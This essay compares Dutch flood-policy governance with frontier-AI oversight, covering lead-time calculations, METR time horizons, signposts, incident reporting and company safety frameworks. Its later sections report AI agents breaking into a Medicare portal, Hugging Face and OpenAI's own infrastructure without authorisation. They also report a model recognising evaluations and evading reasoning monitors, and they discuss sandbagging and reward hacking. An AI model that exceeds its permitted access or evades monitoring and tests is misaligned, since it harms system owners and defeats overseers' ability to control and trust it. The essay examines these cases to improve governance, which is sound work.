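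About a quarter of the measures finished on time or early. They had often started with a preliminary study. The state and the regions shared the costs, and the regional partners helped plan the measures and stayed involved. The Algemene Rekenkamer therefore advised the minister to keep contributing to regional projects. This evidence is useful, but it comes from only about eight projects, and some of the late projects also had shared funding. In his reply, the minister supported the subsidy and cited its results, but said he would weigh the state's contribution to the next phase against the Delta Fund's other tasks.

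The second six-yearly review also suggests that getting other authorities to act remains a problem. Deltaprogramma's list of the review's supporting documents includes a 2026 study by GovernEUR, Erasmus University and Savia of the programme's *doorwerking*, meaning how far its agreements influence others' decisions. The review places this study under the heading of speeding up the work and strengthening the capacity to do it. Twelve years after the delta decisions, the programme's organisers evidently did not think agreement among the partners had been enough.

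### What else could explain the continuity?

Perhaps the memory of the 1953 flood, rather than the programme's design, has protected flood policy from elections. That memory is still alive in parliament. In a 2026 Tweede Kamer debate, an MP described the programme's mission as staying ahead of the next *watersnoodramp*, the word the Dutch use for the 1953 flood. The memory is probably weaker among the public. The OECD's *Water Governance in the Netherlands* (2014) identified an "important awareness gap", and the minister of the time wrote in the preface that few Dutch people knew how much water policy had done for the country. The OECD team consulted more than 150 people in Dutch institutions. The ministry and the association of water boards had commissioned the review, but they had little reason to want this finding.

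The memory of the 1953 flood had also not prevented the backlog in flood defence work before the Delta Programme. Auditors found in 2006 that a quarter of the defences were below standard, even though the flood was more recent then than it is now.

The awareness gap may even have helped the programme. If few people think about dikes, politicians gain little by building them or by campaigning against them. Flood policy can then stay with specialists who largely agree. This protection would be fragile, because it would last only while the costs were too small for most people to notice.

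The water boards are a stronger rival explanation. They had maintained dikes for centuries before the Delta Act, and their taxes already brought in more in 2017 than the Delta Fund spent in 2025. National elections do not interrupt this income. Even if a cabinet had abolished the commissioner in 2013, much of the daily work on dikes and pumps would have continued. But the water boards cannot explain everything, because they could not have rewritten the national flood standards by themselves or decided how to divide the Rhine's water between regions.

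Broad agreement among the parties is at least as important. The House passed the Delta Act unanimously, and in March 2026 parties from left to far right voted for the fund's budget. This agreement is hard to separate from the design because the two probably reinforced each other. The parties could pass the Act because they had agreed on flood protection before there was a commissioner. The joint research and regular meetings that followed may have prevented later disputes. The failed request of 2007 suggests that agreement on the aim needed some kind of organisation before it led to funding.

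Exposure to floods is also unusually visible and widely shared. More than half of the economy lies in areas that could flood, including the largest cities, so no large party can dismiss flooding as a problem for other people. By contrast, the costs of drought fall more heavily on farmers, shipping and nature, and often in different years and regions. The Algemene Rekenkamer cites an estimate that the 2018 drought cost between 450 million and 2.08 billion euros, mostly through damage to farming.

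Within the Delta Programme, fresh water can be roughly compared with flood safety. It has had the same commissioner, yearly plan and fund, but it has lacked the shared exposure and legal standards, and it has lagged behind. The commissioner, plan and fund are therefore probably not enough by themselves.

### Nitrogen, where the parties did not agree

Dutch nitrogen policy shows what can happen to long-term goals without broad support. Nitrogen compounds from livestock, traffic and industry damage protected nature. In 2019, the country's highest administrative court struck down the government's system for issuing permits, and many building projects stopped. A 2021 law set targets for reducing the damage by 2025, 2030 and 2035. The Rutte IV cabinet then planned a fund of about 24 billion euros for the transition in rural areas, more than the Delta Fund would receive in ten years at its present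 size.

Farmers protested for years against the expected cuts in livestock. The BBB, a new party that represented many of them, won the provincial elections of March 2023. In 2024 it joined the Schoof cabinet, which scrapped the fund. Nitrogen policy had a long horizon, statutory targets and a large planned budget, but one change of government removed most of the money.

The comparison is imperfect, partly because the nitrogen fund had not yet become law, whereas the Delta Fund has been in the Water Act from the start. A legal basis might have saved some of the nitrogen fund, but a coalition with a majority could also have repealed the law. The larger difference is probably that dikes cost most households a modest amount in taxes, while the nitrogen plans threatened the livelihoods of a group that could organise.

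This should worry supporters of the Delta Programme, because its next steps look more like nitrogen policy than its first ones did. Strengthening dikes takes some land from a limited number of owners, but accepting saltier water, keeping houses out of low-lying areas and raising the groundwater in farmland would impose large losses on identifiable people. The design has faced little organised opposition from people with that much to lose.

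### Does expert-led planning avoid politics?

Some critics say arrangements like the Delta Programme present political choices as technical ones. It takes value judgments to decide how large a risk of drowning is acceptable, which regions get fresh water in a drought, and who has to give up land. Officials, engineers and regional administrators make many of these decisions before parliament sees a proposal. An MP who wants something else then has to argue against an agreement among hundreds of public bodies.

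The auditors' report gives this criticism some support. The auditors found that the House paid only occasional attention to freshwater shortages, and advised the minister to give members fuller information about the damage and the progress of measures. He answered that he already reports every year on budget day, and before the yearly water debate where relevant. But the auditors had found those reports difficult to use.

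Supporters can reply that parties need common facts to argue usefully about values. *Designing a century ahead* takes roughly this position, arguing that adaptive policy works best if politicians agree to some extent on which facts and sources to rely on and regard a change of plan as a success rather than an admission of failure. Parliament can also still refuse the budget, and water boards hold their own elections. The second review included consultations with residents about flood protection in eastern Brabant and a trial of citizen participation in the Frisian peatlands.

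This reply is fairly convincing for dikes. Most people want to be safe, the law sets the safety standard, and engineers are better than politicians at working out how wide a dike must be. It is much weaker for land and fresh water, where experts can calculate the consequences of each option but have no special authority to choose between them. A few local consultations do not give them that authority. It would help if the programme gave parliament two or three alternatives, showing what each would cost and who would lose from it, even though a single proposal that everyone has already accepted is easier to pass.

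### How much credit each part deserves

The table shows separately whether each feature helped the programme survive elections and whether it helped get measures built, because a feature may have done the first without doing much for the second.

| Feature | Kept the programme going | Got measures built |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly duty | Well supported | Unsupported |
| Commissioner's office | Plausible | Unsupported |
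| Delta Fund | Plausible | Plausible |
| Legal flood standards | Plausible | Plausible |
| Signals | Unsupported | Unsupported |

The best evidence that the design protected flood policy from elections is that cabinets delivered the plan the law requires every September, even after they had resigned. This shows that the yearly duty keeps the plans coming, but there is no similar evidence that it speeds up construction. Freshwater measures fell behind schedule for years even though the reports appeared on time.

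The main evidence for the commissioner's contribution is that participants credited the office with bringing the authorities together, and that commissioners stayed while ministers came and went. The MP who spoke of the next *watersnoodramp* also proposed a working visit with the commissioner and the new minister to prepare the committee for the coming decisions, a small example of how the office carries knowledge from one government to the next. But nobody can observe how the same programme would have gone without a commissioner. His legal tasks also include guarding the progress of the work, and he was unable to prevent long delays on fresh water, at least partly because he cannot give orders to Rijkswaterstaat.

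The Delta Fund kept paying for first-phase freshwater measures after their planned end in 2021, which an ordinary yearly budget might not have done, so it plausibly saved some late projects. But the fund did not determine how much money it received, and the measures it financed entirely, those in the main water system, had the longest average delay.

Legal standards are the clearest difference between flood safety and fresh water. They give water boards a duty and auditors something to measure, which plausibly helped flood safety get a much larger share of the budget. The older standards did not prevent a backlog, however, which weakens the case. Standards also cannot fully explain the larger share, because floods kill people and dike building began several centuries earlier.

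Of the design's features, signals have the weakest claim to have protected flood policy from elections. Warnings about the sea led to valuable research, but the Signal Group was little known, had no formal part in the six-yearly review and could not trigger spending. Nothing in the record suggests that a cabinet kept the programme, or built a measure sooner, because of a signal.

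## Could warnings about frontier AI come early enough?

Whether a warning comes early enough depends on how fast the danger grows and how long the response takes, and both vary far more for frontier AI than for dikes. The Dutch government probably had time for years of study after the 2017 warning about sea level rise, at least for its large storm surge barriers, but it would be rash to count on that much time with frontier AI.

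### Working back from a doubling

If the sea rises steadily, planners subtract the rise they expect during the lead time from the tipping point. Some measures of AI double at regular intervals instead, so the planner has to divide. Let D be the dangerous level, d the number of months in which the measure doubles, and L the lead time in months. The measure doubles L ÷ d times while the response is under way, so the response must begin at

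starting level = D × 2^(−L/d)

Suppose the measure being tracked doubles every 7 months, an illustrative figure. If a law takes 36 months to write, pass and enforce, the measure will double just over five times in that period, so the legislature must start when the measure is at about 3% of the dangerous level. A restriction that takes 3 months can wait until the measure reaches 74% of that level.

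This makes early action hard to defend politically. If the sea rises steadily, half the time is left when it is halfway to a tipping point, but a measure that keeps doubling is only one doubling time away when it is halfway. Someone who proposes the law on time has to argue that a capability is urgent when it is at one thirty-fifth of the level that would do harm.

### The latest doubling time

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the best-known measure of this kind, which comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, has a model try the same tasks, and fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The "50% time horizon" is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. Task length here means the time a skilled person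 needs, which is used as a measure of difficulty. The model usually finishes much faster.

In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that the length of tasks AI can finish had doubled about every 196 days over the whole record and every 131 days since 2023. In November, METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months and that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week.

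The table shows the share of the dangerous level at which a response must begin. The lead times are illustrative.

| Response | Lead time | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take a hosted model offline | 3 days | 99% | 98% |
| Impose a restriction | 3 months | 74% | 56% |
| Write a new rule under an existing law | 12 months | 30% | 10% |
| Pass and enforce a new law | 36 months | 3% | 0.1% |

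The faster rate makes little difference to a response that takes days, but a large difference to a law. If a legislature assumed a doubling time of 7 months and started work when the measure was at 3% of the dangerous level, the measure would reach that level at the faster rate after about 18 months, when the law was only half finished.

Suppose, for illustration, that the danger begins when models can finish tasks of 1,000 hours, about half a year of full-time work. At the latest rate, a legislature that needs 36 months to act should have started when models could manage tasks of about one hour. GPT-5, which METR added to its chart in August 2025, was already at 2 hours and 17 minutes. Going from 40-hour tasks, a week of work, to 1,000-hour tasks would take just under 17 months, so a law begun now would be about 19 months late. A restriction that takes three months to impose could still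 wait more than a year.

METR treats the time people need for each task as known exactly, although that time is often based on a few attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for this uncertainty and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The task lengths were less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way.

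The two errors matter for different responses. An error of a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months at the latest rate. That is minor for a law with a 36-month lead time, but it is longer than the entire lead time of a restriction that takes three months. A 10% error in the doubling time barely affects the restriction, but it roughly halves or doubles the level at which work on the law should start.

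### What task length leaves out

METR's tasks are self-contained, and a computer can check the answers to most of them. The people METR times know as little about the background as a new employee would. Most jobs are messier than these tasks, and METR found that its agents did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole than when a program scored it.

The November update included some tasks that require judgment. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful (Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026)). But newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, whereas models a year ago were clearly below it.

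Multiplying task length by the same factor also does not add the same amount of difficulty each time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for the systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The small difference in difficulty between 2 and 30 minutes may explain some of the rapid growth in time horizons while models were passing through that range.

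The most serious objection comes from company data. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's measure with what OpenAI and Google reported about work inside their companies. One extrapolation for 1 September 2026 gave 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate, 133 times OpenAI's own central estimate, which works out to about 12 minutes. When Naam compared the same models, the gap was smaller, at 33 times for OpenAI and 41 times for Google.

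If harm depends on messy real work, the 33-fold gap could mean about 18 months of extra time (five doublings at the latest rate), and Naam argues that the gap is growing. But some dangerous work is more like the benchmark than like office work. For example, an attacker who tries to break into a computer system soon finds out whether it worked, and can let a model try again. A government would therefore do better to use separate signposts for cyberattacks and for automated research than to rely on one number for AI in general.

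Task length also doesn't show whether a model is inclined to cause harm, who can use it or how good the safeguards are. In Dutch terms it is an environment signpost, like sea level, and these other factors have to be checked separately, like the condition of a dike.

### Seven months of progress, five years of law

OpenAI's agents have also improved quickly at the company's own work. Between March and October 2026, the share of research tasks they completed unaided rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that the mix of tasks changed, so researchers may also have become better at choosing what to delegate. The doubling formula doesn't fit these figures, because a success rate can't go above 100%. But an official who checked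 only every March could have missed most of this change while it was happening.

The EU's AI Act, the best-known general law on AI, took far longer.

| Step in the AI Act | Date | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| The European Commission proposes the law | April 2021 | 0 |
| Parliament and the member states agree on the main points | December 2023 | 32 |
| The Act enters into force | August 2024 | 39 |
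| The first bans apply | February 2025 | 45 |
| Duties for providers of general-purpose models apply | August 2025 | 51 |
| The Commission can enforce those duties | August 2026 | 63 |

Providers whose models were already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, more than six years after the proposal. The length of tasks models can complete would have grown about 900-fold in the 63 months between proposal and enforcement, at METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days.

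The comparison is a little unfair to the legislators, who did adapt the law to a change in the technology. The 2021 proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models, so they added some during the negotiations. They also gave the Commission the power to make a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The Commission need not take years to use that power, even though it took years to create. That legislation is slow is therefore a reason to pass laws that authorise quick responses before anyone knows exactly when they will be needed.

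The Dutch six-yearly review would do even worse. The second one took over three years from start to presentation. At METR's doubling time since 2023, task length grew nearly 500-fold in that time. Over a full six-year cycle, a doubling time of 3.6 months would give 20 doublings, or a factor of about a million. The measure would lose its meaning long before then, so this isn't a forecast. But a review every six years is too infrequent for checking AI thresholds.

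### AI signposts against the Dutch criteria

The Dutch planners wanted signposts to be measurable, timely, reliable, convincing and connected to institutions. AI has one advantage on the first criterion, because it can be measured quickly. METR can test a model with about 1,000 runs in one or two weeks, whereas a trend in the Rhine's summer flow can take decades to distinguish from natural variation in the weather.

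METR's tests become less reliable as models improve. By January 2026, its test suite had few tasks that the newest models could not do, and in May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The longer tasks in the November update help, but at the latest rate of progress, models would outgrow a tenfold extension of the range in about a year. Each extension is also more expensive, because someone has to spend days or weeks on a task to find out how long it takes. As with the Dutch signposts, there is no agreed critical value.

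Public test results can also come too late. METR publishes time horizons only once a model is public, and in mid-2026 it had published none for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. A company can use a model in its own research before releasing it, so some signposts have to be measured inside the companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

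The Rundown AI reports that Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The share doubled at least 4.7 times in six months, and it can't double twice more without passing 100%. A yearly check in January would have found almost nothing to worry about, and the next check would have come after most of the warning time had gone.

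Reliability is a problem even for measures that companies know well. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. A company would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. This comes unusually close to what the Dutch signposts lacked, because it ties a threshold to a response. However, Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss takes no account of the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve problems and write code.

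Pretraining loss and the broader capability measures also show different trends for 2026. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR found that loss in OpenAI's models had fallen four to ten times faster since the beginning of the year than in 2022–2025. Two indexes that combine many benchmarks showed no such break. METR suggests that models also differ in how well they use longer outputs, which would affect the indexes but not the loss. A government would have seen a strong signal if it watched only loss, but no change in trend if it watched only the indexes. A limit on loss alone might also push companies to focus more on reinforcement learning, where Kaplan says large gains in capability have come with almost no change in loss.

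Being convincing may be the hardest criterion to meet. The Dutch institutes that monitor the sea are separate from the bodies that build the dikes, whereas Anthropic's figure of 26% relies partly on ratings by its own model, Claude. METR examined the company from outside and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, which Anthropic redacted because it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but a minister who wanted to act on them would have to ask parliament to trust the assessment without seeing most of its most informative evidence.

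### Models that notice the test

Unlike a river, a model may behave differently when it is being measured, if it recognises the test. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the safety document published with the model in November 2026, reported more signs than before that the model recognised it was being evaluated. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

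A signpost based on test results can be wrong in either direction. Testers can miss a warning if a model behaves well only during tests or deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous skills. They can also get a false alarm if a model finds a way to score well without doing the task, which METR calls reward hacking. People at METR have to review suspicious runs for this so that they don't overestimate what a model can do. More runs don't fix these errors, because the errors aren't random. Testers also need evidence from ordinary use, and test scenarios that a model can't easily distinguish from ordinary use.

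Harm may also occur without a trend that warns of it. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. A smooth curve of task lengths could not have shown when that would happen. Small incidents and near misses could give an earlier warning, much like the Maeslant barrier's alarms, as long as companies record them consistently. But even a perfect record will not warn of a serious incident in time if no smaller incidents of its kind came first.

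### When the response takes days

The comparison with dikes can overstate how early warnings about frontier AI need to come. Even if millions of people use a model, the company can switch it off or limit access within days, provided the model runs only on the company's own servers. In principle, this response needs very little advance warning.

OpenAI's response to the July incident shows that this is possible in practice. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, September 2026) describes how the company shut down the service that its training runs depended on, then restored it with more restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 7 August it restricted its Astra model further, after preliminary evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI's safety framework already defined that category, and the company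 acted before it was certain that the model belonged in it. This is close to the Dutch idea that a weak signal can justify a small step.

The same episode shows how work can shift to other models when only some are restricted. In the training work OpenAI analysed, Astra-class models' use of computing power fell by a further 59% in the week after 7 August. Other models' use rose by 17%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. This shift is fine if the danger is confined to one model, but if the danger comes from the overall pace of development, a limit on one model will do little, and a company or government would also have to restrict total computing power or the kind of work.

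Withdrawing a model quickly also becomes harder as more people depend on it. A hospital or power company that has built its work around a model can't replace it in three days. The authorities could shorten the real lead time by requiring such users to keep a fallback.

Released weights are the clearest exception. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and once a company has published them, anyone can copy and run the model. The company can remove the download page but can't recall the copies. The release is therefore the decision point, and any test that could change the decision has to be finished by then. Stolen weights can't be recalled either, so security must also be in place before a model becomes dangerous enough to be worth stealing.

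### What to authorise in advance, and how often to look

Responses that take days lose their advantage if people first spend months arguing about who may order them. At least these would have to be authorised before a signal arrives:

- taking a hosted model offline or limiting who can use it;
- pausing a training run, or a company's own use of a new model;
- moving a model into a more secure environment;
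- holding back the release of weights until the agreed tests are complete.

Someone has to write down the trigger for each measure, as the Dutch did for the Maeslant barrier, along with who decides and what would end the measure. The first three measures are mostly reversible, and a two-week pause after a false alarm wastes money and time, which is a good reason to set their triggers low. Releasing weights is irreversible, so the company should have to show that release is acceptable before going ahead.

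New legal powers, trained inspectors and highly secure data centres may take years to put in place, so work on them has to begin before there is a clear signal. At the latest rate of growth, a three-year project would have to start at about a thousandth of the dangerous level, and nobody could recognise a signal that small with confidence. Dutch flood defences with long lead times present the same difficulty.

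The time between reviews also counts as delay, because a measure can cross its threshold the day after one. If reviews take place every R months, the lead time in the formula becomes R + L. For a restriction that takes 3 months, with a doubling time of 3.6 months, this gives:

| Time between reviews | Share of the dangerous level at which to act |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 46% |
| 3 months | 31% |
| 12 months | 6% |
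| 6 years | Less than 0.0001% |

Quarterly reviews seem about right for the quick measures. Task length would not quite double between reviews, and one or two weeks of testing would fit into each round. The companies would also have to test each major new model before using it widely in their own work, because a model that arrives in the first week of a quarter could otherwise go untested until the last week.

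A yearly forecast can go out of date even faster than a yearly review. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a median forecast that the best 50% time horizon would be 24 hours at the end of 2026. On 20 February, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, which was one doubling short of the forecast with ten months of the year left.

A yearly plan like the Delta Programme would still suit slower work, such as budgets, staffing and new legislation, provided the quarterly reviews could change it during the year. More frequent reviews also produce more false alarms. If ten unrelated signposts were each tested four times a year at the 5% level, chance alone would trigger at least one false alarm in 87% of years. An authority can tolerate this if its first response is a closer look or a short pause, but it would soon lose support if every alarm led to a long shutdown.

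## Authority, information and money when companies create the risk

Dutch public bodies own the dikes, measure the water and collect the taxes that pay for the work. With frontier AI, private companies build the models, hold most of the test results and decide when to switch a model off. If a government copied the Delta Act word for word, the new official would have a right to question ministers, but the ministers would lack the information to answer.

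There seems to be no published proposal for an AI commissioner on the Dutch model. The Dutch cabinet did reply to a *Nationaal AI Deltaplan* in November 2026. According to 1848.nl's *Reactie op het AI Deltaplan en het rapport Europe2031* (2026), the cabinet understood the plan's core message to be that the Netherlands and Europe must act now to keep control of their own future. Blom, a co-author of the plan, argues in *Input voor Rondetafelgesprek “Optimaal Benutten van AI-kansen”* that whoever develops and owns AI increasingly decides where economic value arises, and that Europe hardly plays a part. These arguments concern economic and strategic position and have little to do with the commissioner or the Delta Fund. Any lessons for AI from the Dutch design must therefore be inferred from the Dutch record.

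### Offices with less protection than the commissioner

Three public bodies do some of the work that an AI commissioner would do. The table compares them with the Delta Commissioner.

| | Delta Commissioner | UK AI Security Institute | US center for AI standards | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Act of parliament | None of its own | None when a House committee approved a bill in June 2026 | A European Commission decision of January 2024; the AI Act gives it tasks |
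| Term of its head | Up to seven years, renewable once | None in law | None in law | None in law |
| Dismissal | By royal decree, no grounds required | No special protection | No special protection | No protection beyond that of other Commission officials |
| Duty to publish | Yearly programme, with the cabinet's response | None in law | None in law | No yearly report of its own; the Commission must evaluate the office by August 2028 |

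The British institute has the expertise but no powers. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, calls the institute's work invaluable and notes that it depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. Such cooperation does not guarantee that the institute sees a model before release, hears about incidents, or gets its way when its assessment differs from the company's. The government had earlier promised to put the institute on a statutory footing (SCL, *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*), but in November 2026 the committee still found no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. In early 2026 the institute had an interim director, Adam Beaumont, formerly of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ (*AI Security Institute*).

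The American center shows how vulnerable such an office can be. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has since also served as acting director. The center also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials said the White House recently asked staff to report to it informally, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Critics fear that the center will tone down its findings to suit the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring it more attention and money. The center has also been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because the president prefers that term.

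Congress could give the center a firmer basis by writing it into law, and the House science committee has voted unanimously for a bill that would do so (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). A wider bill, the FRONTIER Act, had not yet reached the committee stage in late August. A congressman was then pressing for a September session and for new rules on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). A statute would not have saved the director unless it limited the reasons for dismissal. The Delta Act sets no such limits. The Dutch commissioner has been safe because successive ministers tolerated him, and a director in Washington could not count on the same tolerance.

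The EU AI Office, by contrast, has strong powers but little independence. It is part of the European Commission, which since August 2026 has been able to demand documents from companies, evaluate their models and order restrictions. But its head is an ordinary Commission official, and the Commission has to weigh safety against trade, industry and relations with the United States.

People who want to strengthen AI institutes disagree about whether the same office should advise and enforce. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends making the British institute an independent technical body but not a regulator, because regulating would threaten its standing as a trusted adviser. Responding to a related argument in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie objects that the institute can't compel companies to deal with it and has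 no powers to respond if it finds a serious risk. The Dutch experience partly supports both views. The commissioner has got on well with the other authorities partly because he can't give them orders. However, water boards have a legal duty to keep dikes up to standard, so somebody must act when advice is ignored. An AI adviser without enforcement powers therefore makes sense only if a separate regulator has them.

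The Netherlands may soon have a chance to design such an office from the start. Prime minister Rob Jetten responded favourably in September 2026 to a proposal for a Dutch AI safety institute (Nieuws.nl's *Jetten wil ook AI-veiligheidsinstituut in Nederland* (2026)). A fixed term, a short list of grounds for dismissal, and a yearly report that the cabinet must answer would take almost no effort to include at that stage.

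### Ninety-two days

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that works through a task on its own, was researching medical spending in Australia. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one government institute, then broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI had not asked it to break in. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models.

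The table follows the news from there. Its dates come from documents the government released to parliament, as told in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), except the last, which comes from ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). (Prime minister Anthony Albanese first dated the breach to 18 July.)

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
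|---|---|---|
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident, after reviewing billions of agent runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox meant for tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff of the agency that runs Medicare find the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of it | 92 |
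| 24 September | Albanese makes the breach public | 97 |

The harm was small. The government found no sign that the agent had reached personal information, and deputy prime minister Richard Marles called the data "not particularly sensitive". But the length of tasks AI can complete would have grown by nearly 80% in those 92 days, at the doubling time that METR's latest figures imply.

The 92 days consisted of three delays, and each needs a different remedy. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice, then at least 29 days to tell anyone in Australia, and the government took 9 days to inform its own leaders. A reporting deadline would have shortened only the second delay. The third calls for a staffed contact point that every AI company knows about.

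The first delay is the hardest to remedy by law, because a company can't report what it hasn't seen. The same problem occurred when an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to people familiar with the investigation, OpenAI did not notice until well after the threat had been contained and the FBI had been alerted (iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*). A duty to report should therefore come with a duty to monitor and to keep records detailed enough for someone else to check.

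The Delta Commissioner's right to information would not have helped in the Medicare case even if it had applied to companies. Ministers give him information when he asks for it, which works because he knows which dikes and rivers to ask about. Nobody in Canberra knew there was anything to ask OpenAI about. Even after the email, officials were not confident that they understood what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them on 22 September. An AI office needs companies to report serious incidents without being asked, and it must also be able to request test results, logs and access to models.

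Near misses belong in these reports too. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reports that the agent activity may have compromised three other Australian government systems. Four break-ins in one country would suggest a pattern rather than an accident, but no victim could see that from its own logs.

OpenAI announced a voluntary framework for tracking and disclosing such behaviour the week before the breach became public. Governments have begun to consider compulsory frameworks, and Australia plans AI safety legislation in 2027. In Britain, AI minister Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told parliament about a series of incidents over the summer. The AI Security Institute itself had reported one of them, so any compulsory framework needs to cover testers too. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against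 growing AI risks* (2026) says the government will consider reporting of serious incidents and near misses as part of its cyber security bill. A clause the government proposed for the bill in October would let it inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world (Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*). That power is much closer to what an AI commissioner would need than anything in the Delta Act, although it's doubtful how far Britain could enforce it against a company with no staff or customers there.

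Access also has to cover evidence about safety in general. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) points out that safety claims for AI systems still come from the companies or from assessors the companies choose. It proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators. This would resemble the Dutch arrangement, in which a water board doesn't pick the meteorologists who project the sea level.

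### Companies write their own triggers

The main AI companies each have a safety framework that lists the capabilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. These frameworks are the nearest thing AI has to the Maeslant barrier's closing level. The table gives the rules from the three best-known frameworks, using versions published in 2025 and early 2026.

| Framework | Who decides | Who can change the text |
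|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | The board, after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by an internal safety group; a board committee can reverse the decision | Company leadership, by the same procedure |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Internal governance councils | The company |

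None of the three frameworks requires an outsider to approve a decision or a new version. Anthropic goes furthest in separating the people who run the company from those who approve changes, but it also made the most striking change. Its first policy, in 2023, promised to pause training if a model's capabilities got ahead of its safeguards. Version 3, in February 2026, dropped that as a unilateral promise. The company argued that stopping alone would achieve little while competitors carried on, and offered regular public risk reports instead. OpenAI's framework similarly allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

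Both clauses openly acknowledge the pressure companies are under, and the frameworks do have some effect. OpenAI restricted its Astra model in August 2026 on preliminary evidence. But if a company can change its own trigger in response to a competitor, the trigger is weakest when competition is fiercest, which is also when it matters most. Rijkswaterstaat, by contrast, can't raise the water level at which the Maeslant barrier closes just because the competing port of Antwerp has stayed open.

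Two laws now back these documents with legal duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies mainly to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train the largest models. The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes a model has if its training used more than a certain amount of computation.

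| Subject | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish it, follow it and review it every year | Assess and reduce systemic risks; a voluntary code, which all three companies signed, requires a framework that the AI Office can see |
| Changing the framework | Publish important changes within 30 days, with reasons | Under the code, send updates to the AI Office |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury | Report "without undue delay" |
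| Power to restrict a model | None | The Commission can require it |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher |

SB 53 requires a developer to follow its own published standard, but allows it to lower that standard if it publishes the new text and gives a reason within 30 days. The disclosure still has some value, as it does in the Netherlands, where a cabinet can change the Delta Programme only in a document that parliament receives. The law also requires large developers to send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months, which is about the right frequency for a technology changing this fast.

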